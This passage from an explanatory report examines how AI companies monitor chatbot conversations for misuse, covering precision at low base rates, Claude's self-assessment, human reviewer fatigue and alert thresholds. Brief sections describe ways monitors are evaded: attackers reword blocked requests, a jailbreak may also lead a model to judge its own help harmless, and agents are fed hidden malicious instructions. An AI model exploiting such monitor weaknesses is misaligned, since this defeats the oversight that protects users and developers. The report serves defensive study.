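OpenAI also uses a cascade. Smaller, faster classifiers select what to send to its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about a written policy. OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delaying the reply, so the user may see harmful text before the check finishes. For GPT-6 Astra, the company has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools, and it says this takes significant computing power.

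### More context and whole accounts

The exchange classifier is an example of a more general method, showing the monitor more of the context around a message. Context can correct both false positives and false negatives. A recipe for poison looks less alarming after twenty messages about the plot of a detective story, while a threat makes a later question about train timetables look more alarming.

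Reading more text takes more compute. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that see a single message with monitors that see the transcript so far. In a 30-message conversation, a monitor that rereads the transcript after each message reads 465 messages in all (1 + 2 + ... + 30), 15.5 times as many as one that reads each message once. More context also gives an attacker more room to mislead the monitor with a reassuring story.

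Using evidence from a whole account reduces false alarms further. In an invented example, 1 user in 10,000 is harmful, everyone has 50 conversations a month, and ten of the harmful user's conversations are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% per conversation. If the company opened a case after a single flag, it would open one on about 40% of harmless users, and only about one case in 4,000 would involve a harmful user. If it waited for five flags, it would still catch 99% of harmful users. Assuming the monitor's errors are independent, it would wrongly flag only 0.015% of harmless users, and about 40% of cases would involve a harmful user.

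But errors within an account are rarely independent. If 1 harmless user in 1,000, like the crime novelist, reaches five flags every month, precision falls to about 8%. Counting flags filters out random errors but reinforces those that come from a person's work or style. The rule also misses almost everyone who has just one harmful conversation, and it can't act before the fifth flag. It therefore works much better for repeated fraud or hacking than for suicide.

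Some misuse is visible only when requests are examined together, because an attacker can divide a break-in into requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Single-request screening is poorly suited to such cases, but it was the only method Anthropic had for business customers who don't allow it to keep their data.

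Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an Anthropic system in public testing since November 2026, stores a customer's conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the conversations for patterns across requests. If they find one, they send the customer's security team a case that contains no prompts or replies. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. This protects privacy well, but Anthropic's staff would need customers to tell them how many of the alerts are false.

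### Narrower definitions and harmless lookalikes

A company can also narrow what counts as harm. Suppose 2,000 conversations a day mention suicide and 100 of these include a plan (invented figures). A monitor that flags every mention has a precision of 5% for plans. If a monitor that looks for plans catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,900 conversations, it raises 80 true and 190 false alerts, a precision of about 30%. But it misses 20 conversations that include a plan, and many people who are in despair without a plan no longer get any attention from reviewers.

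A narrower definition helps only if the monitor can apply it. If the company rewrote its rules but the monitor still flagged every mention of suicide, alerts that used to count as true would now count as false.

Traditional classifiers learn a definition from thousands of labelled examples, so changing it requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead reads the operator's written policy along with each conversation and reasons about whether the policy applies, so the operator can narrow the definition by editing the policy. Reasoning takes time, and OpenAI recommends the approach where speed matters less than a good, explainable decision.

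Restricting a classifier to one subject also makes its task easier. Anthropic reports that, in a test on artificial conversations, a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged almost 95% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. A test with no false positives can only show that the rate is below some limit, which depends on how many harmless conversations were tested. A company also needs a separate classifier for every other danger, and each will have its own false positives.

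Training a monitor on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones directly targets false positives. A monitor trained only on bomb-making instructions and cake recipes may learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous. It needs examples of chemistry homework to learn the difference, which is one reason Anthropic's constitution lists permitted content as well as forbidden content.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* tested the monitor Latent Guard, at its published threshold, on matched sets of similar-looking harmful and harmless prompts. For every model, the share of harmful prompts Latent Guard missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to nearly 100%. Random flagging gives a sum of 100%, since a monitor that flags 30% of all prompts at random misses 70% of the harmful ones and flags 30% of the harmless ones. An alert from Latent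 Guard therefore gave almost no information about whether a prompt in these sets was harmful.

The monitor's own false alerts are the best source of lookalikes. When a reviewer dismisses an alert, the developer can add the conversation to the training data as a harmless example. But some of these labels may be wrong. If reviewers mistakenly dismiss 5% of the 80 true alerts in the chatbot example, four harmful conversations a day enter the training data as harmless. These are probably among the least obvious ones, so training on them makes the monitor more likely to miss the cases where it was most useful. Attackers can also imitate whatever the monitor has been trained to treat as harmless, for example by making a request resemble homework.

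### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that combines several of these methods (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). After each reply, the system gives Claude a short extra instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the assessment.

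The method adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and stored its intermediate calculations in what is called the KV cache. A separate model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The added computation is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese press account.

According to the same account, Anthropic trained the system in two steps. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments based on the safety rules, and Claude learned to reproduce them. Anthropic left the conversations out of the training signal so that Claude would not learn to imitate harmful text. Claude then practised in simulated settings, where it earned rewards for using the correct format, spotting violations, naming the right category and subcategory, saying correctly whether it had refused, and giving a priority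 score close to the stronger model's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the precision these rates would imply if the classifier's labels were correct. In the high-priority column, only high-priority conversations count as harmful, and all others are assumed to have a 1% false positive rate.

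| Base rate (share of conversations) | Precision, all potential harm | False alerts per true alert | Precision, high-priority harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.3 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 13 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 130 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 1,300 | 0.09% |

The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches only 20% of the rest, self-assessment's true recall is about 66%. The stronger classifier's false alarms may distort the figure even more. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags more than twelve harmless conversations for every harmful one, so matching 78% of its flags would mostly mean repeating its false alarms. Some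 of self-assessment's apparent false positives may also be real harm that the stronger classifier missed. Human labels on a random sample of the disagreements would show which of these effects is largest.

凤凰网 reports that recall at a 1% false positive rate rose sharply with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. (The 96% and Fable 5's 78% presumably come from different tests.) When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall for those harms hardly fell. That is an advantage over a classifier that covers only the categories its developers thought of in advance.

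Self-assessment has been running since June 2026 and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it flags conversations for later investigation without blocking them. When Anthropic tested it as a blocker, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a request blocked can reword it until it passes. Flagging in the background gives them no such feedback, but it delays the response. The system groups its flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. That is soon enough to stop a long fraud campaign but could be too late for someone in danger that evening.

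Anthropic reports that, in one investigation, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. The company sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. In September, self-assessment also led the company to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say other methods had not identified some of the large-scale misuse that self-assessment revealed.

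These cases suit a monitor with a 1% false positive rate because one account produces so many true flags. But a large harmless customer also collects many false flags, about 1,000 a month if it has 100,000 conversations. The nightly grouping therefore has to account for how much each customer uses Claude, or it will mainly find the biggest customers.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that the same model both answers and judges. A jailbreak that gets Claude to help may also get it to judge the help harmless, whereas a separate small classifier understands less but has not been part of the conversation. The discoveries since June show that self-assessment catches things the other classifiers miss, but not how often it misses the requests that fooled Claude itself. O’Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and independent controls,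 as Anthropic does.

The priority score helps with false alarms by changing the order in which people read the alerts. OpenAI's classifier for abuse images gives reviewers a score for the same purpose. Suppose reviewers can read 500 of the 10,079 daily alerts in the original chatbot example. In random order, they would find about four of the 80 true ones. If a ranking placed 60 of the 80 among the first 500, precision among the alerts they read would be 12%. The other 20 would be left among more than 9,500 unread false alerts and might never be read.

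Ranking alerts works best here if the ranking reflects how likely each one is to be true. An urgency score also reflects how bad the harm would be, so a thriller about a poisoned reservoir might rank above a clumsy but genuine attempt at fraud, and the top of the queue could fill up with alarming stories. If the monitor scored probability and severity separately, the company could decide how much weight to give each.

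## What happens to reviewers when most alerts are false?

The monitor in the chatbot example raises 10,079 alerts a day, of which 80 are true. If each takes three minutes to review, reviewers spend about 504 hours a day on alerts, four on the true ones and 500 on the false ones. That requires 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Because alerts arrive seven days a week and most people work five, the company needs about 88 reviewers, and more to cover holidays and sick leave. At five minutes per alert, the time Erbacher assumed for security analysts, it would need 105 people on duty each day.

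Staffing is also very sensitive to the false positive rate. Tuzhykov saw Tuteliq Detect's rate rise by half from one release to the next. If the chatbot monitor's rate rose by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.5%, the company would need another 31 people on duty.

### Alerts that nobody reads

If the company has only 40 reviewers on duty, they read 6,400 alerts a day and leave 3,679 unread. If they work through the alerts in order of arrival, about 110,000 are waiting after 30 days, and a new alert waits 17 days, which is too late to help someone planning suicide that night. If they start with the newest alerts, they respond quickly to the ones they reach but never read 37% of the total.

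The monitor's recall therefore overstates how much harm the company finds:

recall in practice = monitor's recall × share of true alerts read × share of those that reviewers recognise

If the reviewers read alerts without any ranking and never misjudge one, recall in practice is 80% × 63.5%, or 51%.

A good ranking reduces this loss, but a team can still be too small. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, so roughly 1 in 22 of those top-scoring tweets was hateful.

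The researchers then simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hatefulness with early engagement. The number of moderators Twitter reportedly had would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce exposure in German, but a similar reduction in Arabic required at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

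Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists online because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. Their conclusion is convincing for hate speech, but a harm that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 is 29 times rarer than hate speech. Reviewers would have to read about 29 times as many cases to find each harmful one, even if the classifier ranked them as well as it ranks hate speech.

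### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Reviewers may also read a true alert and fail to recognise it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

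In the chatbot example, 0.8% of the alerts are true. If reviewers missed 30% of the true alerts, they would confirm 56 of the 80, even with enough staff to read everything. A team of 40 would confirm about 36, so recall in practice would be 36%.

The effect seems to have two causes, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty answers, which people will correct if they get the chance. But forcing people to slow down has helped little in other experiments, and volunteers in the study by Kunar and colleagues still missed cancers even though they could correct their previous answer.

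Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal screening, but fewer when they read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and calls it particularly stubborn.

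One kind of target can be rare even when targets as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 rarest items, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who mostly see fraud might likewise overlook an occasional plan for violence.

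Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, and majority votes among seven students missed even more.

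A majority vote can catch fewer true alerts than a single reviewer when each reviewer misses most of them. Suppose three reviewers each miss 60% of true alerts, independently of one another. All three recognise a true alert 6.4% of the time (0.4³), and exactly two do so 28.8% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6). A majority therefore recognises it 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. If each reviewer missed only 20%, the majority would miss about 10%.

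Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Too Much of the Same*, where people did worse on whatever was common. In their study, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers.

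Epping's students knew the share of cancerous cells, but participants in the galaxy study did not know the share of smooth galaxies and got no feedback. New reviewers may therefore confirm too many alerts if they expect half to be real, while experienced reviewers may dismiss too many if they know that almost all are false. All these experiments used images, so it is uncertain how large either effect would be for people who read conversations.

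### Helping reviewers catch rare cases

A company can add known true cases to the queue so that reviewers see them more often. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested this by having screeners check five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons common only in the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on that set and that the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

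The chatbot company would have to add about 1,030 known cases a day to make 10% of alerts true, which would increase the workload by a tenth. Making half of them true would require about 9,900 and nearly double the workload. The company could also use the known cases to measure how many true alerts its reviewers recognise.

However, measures that reduce misses often increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people miss 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. The researchers found no change in their ability to tell images with cancer from images without it, so the volunteers had in effect lowered their threshold for reporting cancer. In the chatbot example, each percentage-point rise in the share of false alerts that reviewers confirm adds 100 wrongly confirmed conversations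 a day.

Reviewers can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. If they consistently underestimate rare harm, the company can use cases with known answers to correct their estimates:

log-odds after correction = α × log-odds of the estimate + β

The known cases determine α and β. In an invented example where both are 1, an estimate of 30% would become 54%. Epping and colleagues tested this on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. Groups of nine who voted yes or no missed 28% of these cells. When the groups gave probabilities instead, and both the individual estimates and the group averages were corrected, they missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. But getting nine opinions on every alert would take 567 people in the chatbot example, so the method makes more sense for a small number of serious cases.

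Fewer false alerts would help reviewers more than any of this. The cascade described earlier produces 85 true alerts and 100 false ones a day, which one person could read in about nine hours. If reviewers missed 7% of the true alerts, as Wolfe's volunteers did when half the displays contained a tool, they would confirm 79 harmful conversations a day instead of 56.

### Alarm fatigue

People may also respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. Some of the best figures on how many alerts staff handle come from hospitals. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In outside evaluations, its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (good), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation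 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The researchers set thresholds at which each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one.

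The table gives the new version's results. The share of visits flagged is calculated from the sepsis rate, recall and precision.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False positive rate | Precision | Visits flagged | Alerts per true alert, 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 19% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 15% | 26 |
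| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 8% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 5% | 21 |

The last column is much worse than the precision suggests, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. If a patient develops sepsis three days after an alert, the visit counts as correctly flagged, but every alert more than 12 hours before the onset counts as false in the last column. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced their number, but the remaining alerts still had low precision.

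Wong and colleagues measured the number of alerts, not whether doctors and nurses began to ignore them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on network security teams, suggests ways to detect fatigue. One sign is a high share of alerts on which analysts never reach a decision, and another is a high share of harmless alerts that they wrongly label malicious. Each centre sets its own threshold for what counts as high.

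The share of alerts left without a decision doesn't show whether the cause is fatigue or a shortage of staff. In the chatbot example, the team of 40 would leave 37% of alerts without a decision even if every reviewer were fully attentive. A company could test for fatigue by planting known true cases and checking whether reviewers miss more of them after long runs of false alerts. Tiredness within a session may matter less than it seems. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over 150 images, and Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that the loss of attention seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms.

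### Costs to users and moderators

Every false alert that a person reads exposes a private conversation. In the chatbot example, that is about 3.6 million conversations a year. The intrusion is greater if reviewers also look at the user's history.

Some users are also penalized for things they didn't do. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier, reviewers wrongly confirm about 500 harmless conversations a day as harmful. A user who is wrongly suspended may lose access to months of work, and an appeal adds another case to the queue.

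After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI moved to strengthen its reporting system. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more wrongful flags as a result, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He points to parents caught by automated reporting of child abuse images after they photographed their child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. These examples show how hard such errors can be to undo, but not how often they happen.

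False alerts can also be distressing to read, because a monitor flags content that resembles harm. Tonneau and colleagues found that, among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. A moderator who checks alerts about child abuse may spend hours reading disturbing fiction. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey of moderation methods, calls reviewers' well-being a critical concern and lists possible responses, including counselling, group therapy and screening of job applicants.

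Better tools can reduce the distress and the workload. According to the same survey, platforms locate the part of a video that may break the rules, and group near-duplicates so that moderators don't judge the same material repeatedly. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that modifies hateful text before moderators read it. Its designers argue that this can also encourage more careful decisions. But a moderator may still need the exact words to decide whether a threat is serious.

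### Can AI reviewers replace people?

An AI reviewer could read all 10,079 alerts as they arrive, which would eliminate the backlog and spare most harmless users from having a stranger read their conversations. If it judges each conversation separately, a long run of false alerts can't affect its next decision. But it can still learn to miss rare cases if the people who label its training data miss them. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the group votes that had missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers missed 24%.

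Test results can make AI reviewers look better than they would be on a real queue. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024), Google's PaLM 2 language model reached 98.7% accuracy on election misinformation and 91.1% on hate speech, judged against human raters. But 40,000 of the 50,000 comments in the dataset broke Google's rules, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 alerts in the chatbot example are true. If an AI reviewer were right about 91.1% of both true and false alerts, it would send people 73 true alerts and about 890 false ones. They would have 90% fewer alerts to read, but only 7.6% of the remaining alerts would be true, far too few to justify suspending users automatically.

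OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 also had very low precision when Tonneau and colleagues tested it on representative tweets at a high-recall setting. Models have improved since then and may do better. But some errors will probably remain, because hateful and merely offensive language overlap and even trained annotators agreed only moderately on which was which. The researchers recommend that AI select what to review and people make the decisions.

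If an AI reviewer dismissed 90% of the alerts, the ones left for people would probably be the hardest. If those took ten minutes each instead of three, the company would still need 21 people on duty, a third of the original 63.

An AI reviewer's mistakes are also more uniform than a human team's. Different people may judge the same crime novelist differently, but one model may wrongly confirm the alerts on every chapter. An appeal to the same model would then probably fail. An attacker who finds wording that gets the model to dismiss an alert can reuse it.

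Dismissing obvious false alerts is the easiest task to hand over to AI. Bans and reports to the police need human judgment because the consequences are serious and the evidence is often ambiguous. OpenAI still has trained staff review such cases. People also have to check what the AI dismisses. In the example with 91.1% accuracy, it would dismiss about 7 true alerts a day along with 9,109 false ones. Six people could check a random 1,000 of these each day, but they would find only about five true alerts a week, so the company would need several weeks to estimate how much harm the AI was missing.

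## How should the alert threshold be set?

A company can set its alert threshold by weighing missed events against false alarms, by limiting alerts to what its reviewers can handle, or by capping the false positive rate. All three methods use the same ranking of conversations, but they place the cutoff at very different points.

Suppose the company in the chatbot example sorts a day's conversations by score and later learns which were harmful. The figures in the table are invented but consistent with the earlier assumptions.

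| Conversations, by score | Number | Harmful | Chance that each is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| Next | 360 | 20 | 5.6% |
| Next | 9,579 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Next | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| Rest | 979,921 | 5 | 0.0005% |

The monitor's current threshold lies just below the third row, which gives the familiar 10,079 alerts, 80 of them true.

### The expected-cost rule

An alert is worth raising if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

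alert when probability of harm > cost of an alert / (loss from a missed case × chance that acting prevents it)

If missing a case is 1,000 times as bad as doing a review, and review always prevents the harm, the break-even probability is 0.1%. The company should then review the conversations in the first four rows, which total 20,079 a day, twice as many as it flags now. More than 99% of the alerts would be false, but reviewers would find 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. At three minutes per conversation, the reviews would require 126 people on duty. Low precision can therefore be the right choice when responding to an alert costs little.

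The result depends heavily on the chance that acting prevents the harm. If that chance is 50%, the break-even probability doubles to 0.2%, and only the first three rows are worth reading. If reviewers recognise 70% of true alerts and the help they arrange works half the time, the chance is 35%, the break-even probability is 0.29%, and only the first 500 conversations are worth reading. The alerts in the third row are then not worth reading, even though the average precision of all 10,079 alerts, 0.8%, is well above 0.29%. A company should therefore compare the break-even probability with the precision of its lowest-scoring alerts.

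*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

A more expensive response needs a higher threshold unless it works better. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, the economic analysis mentioned earlier, found that to be cost-effective, cognitive behavioural therapy needed predictions of suicide attempts only about twice as precise as follow-up contact did. The therapy cost about eleven times as much ($1,088 a year compared with $96), according to HealthDay's *suicide risk prediction models appear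 cost effective in clinical practice*, so the analysis presumably assumed that it prevents more attempts.

The loss can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that must approve or refuse credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is only above 3.8%. A chatbot company might use a much lower threshold for a plan to make a biological weapon than for a petty scam.

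Elkan warns that it is easy to make the mistake of measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, a company that counted a missed harm as a loss of 1,000 reviews and a prevented harm as a gain of 1,000 would count the same harm twice and set the break-even probability at half the correct value.

### The capacity rule

A company with enough staff to read 500 alerts a day can read the 500 highest-scoring conversations, as in the earlier example of ranked alerts. It needs only a good ranking and doesn't have to decide how much worse a missed harmful event is than a false alarm.

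Hospitals often set the threshold by choosing what share of patients to flag. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems planning to use suicide prediction models consider flagging the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of scores, and weigh accuracy against staff capacity and how well the intervention works. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, on end-of-life care, treats alerts on 5% to 20% of patients as a reasonable workload. At 10%, each model would have raised about six alerts a day.

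Setting the threshold to achieve a fixed recall instead can overwhelm staff when a model moves to a new setting. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. To catch 90% of deaths, it had to flag 37% of patients in one hospital dataset and 75% in another. When the researchers limited alerts to 10% of patients, recall fell from 52% in the first dataset to 34% in the second. A company that limits alerts this way therefore has to keep measuring recall, because its reviewers will be just as busy when the monitor gets worse.

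The capacity rule also takes the number of staff as given. After the first 500 conversations in the example, reviewers would have to read about 480 more for each harmful one they found. If the company believes that catching a harmful conversation is worth 1,000 reviews and that review always works, it should hire more people. It can use expected costs to decide how many reviewers to employ and the capacity rule to organise their day. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* similarly recommends that hospitals test how the best threshold changes with the number of beds and staff.

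### The fixed-error rule

A company can also cap the false positive rate and catch as much harm as possible within the cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. In the example, a cap of 0.01% allows about 100 false alerts a day, so the company would flag only the conversations in the first row and find 40 harmful ones.

| Rule | Assumption | Alerts a day | Harmful conversations found | Precision |
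|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | A missed case costs 1,000 reviews, and review always works | 20,079 | 95 | 0.5% |
| Capacity | Staff can read 500 alerts | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Fixed error | At most 0.01% of harmless conversations flagged | 140 | 40 | 29% |

A cap on the false positive rate makes most sense when a false positive directly hurts the user, for example by blocking an answer. This is because the cap limits the share of harmless conversations affected, however rare harm is. It doesn't guarantee any level of precision, which still falls as harm becomes rarer.

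Researchers commonly use this rule for language models. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict a harmful reply while the model is still writing it. Its designers chose the threshold that caught the most harmful replies within the first 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) while flagging at most 10% of safe ones. With the open model Qwen3-8B, the monitor caught 90% of the harmful replies in the data used to set the threshold, or 77% when the cap was 5%. Even the 5% cap is hundreds of times higher than the 0.008% that would make half the alerts true in the chatbot example.

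The company has to allow for luck when it sets the threshold on a sample. One method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* accepts a threshold only if

n/(n + 1) × measured false positive rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap

where n is the number of harmless conversations in the sample. For a cap of 0.008%, n must be at least 12,499 even if the threshold flags none of them. This keeps the rate under the cap on average over many possible samples, but one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

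Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets a stricter condition by requiring 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the false positive rate within the cap. This takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% cap and roughly 37,500 for a 0.008% cap, the same number as in the earlier calculation for a test with no false positives.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if real traffic resembles the sample. Gao tested monitors on AI agents that had read a hidden malicious instruction, and set thresholds meant to raise a false alarm in at most 10% of cases. The main monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of the test cases. Gao calculates that the 18.7% rate had only about a 0.2% chance of arising by luck, and attributes it to a difference between the test cases and those used to set the thresholds. In another experiment, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases,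 too few for even a 10% cap, so Gao set no threshold, which is better than reporting the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

### Comparing monitors when costs are uncertain

A company may not know exactly how many false alerts it would accept to find one more harmful conversation. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method for this situation. It starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest probability of harm at which the decision-maker would act. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

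The same odds convert false positives into true positives, much as an exchange rate converts one currency into another:

net benefit = true positives / cases − (false positives / cases) × t / (1 − t)

A decision curve plots net benefit against t. A useful monitor's curve should lie above the curve for acting on every case and above zero, the net benefit of acting on no cases.

The next table compares the original chatbot monitor (80% recall, 1% false positive rate) with a stricter one (50% recall, 0.01% false positive rate). It gives net benefit per 1,000,000 conversations, so a value of 70 means the monitor is as useful as one that finds 70 harmful conversations with no false alerts.

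| Threshold probability | False alerts as bad as one miss | Review everything | Original monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 999 | −901 | 70 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | −10,000 | −21 | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | −111,000 | −1,031 | 39 |

The original monitor is better than the stricter one if a missed case is worse than about 330 false alerts. A company that can't decide whether a missed case is as bad as 500 false alerts or 5,000 can therefore choose the original monitor. If a missed case is only as bad as 99 false alerts, the original monitor is worse than no monitor.

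The method has also been useful for rare harms in medicine. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* studied patients prescribed medication for opioid dependence. Screening everyone was about as good as using the model to choose whom to screen at thresholds up to 0.06%, above which the model was better. A clinic willing to screen more than about 1,700 people to find one at risk would therefore gain little from the model.

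Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing t from the curve. The stricter monitor has its highest net benefit at the top of the table, but only because false alerts are given almost no weight there. The company has to first choose a reasonable range for t by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alert, and then see which monitor has the highest net benefit within that range.

### Turning scores into probabilities

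The capacity and fixed-error rules work with any score that ranks conversations well. The expected-cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1 in 1,000 conversations with a stated risk of 0.1% are harmful. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. They cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and, as a result, did worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy.

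Safety monitors are especially likely to be miscalibrated, because developers often train them on samples in which half the conversations are harmful. If that is the only difference from real traffic, the correction is simple:

odds in deployment = odds according to the monitor × (odds of harm in deployment / odds of harm in training)

This follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The evidence in the conversation stays the same, and only the odds beforehand change.

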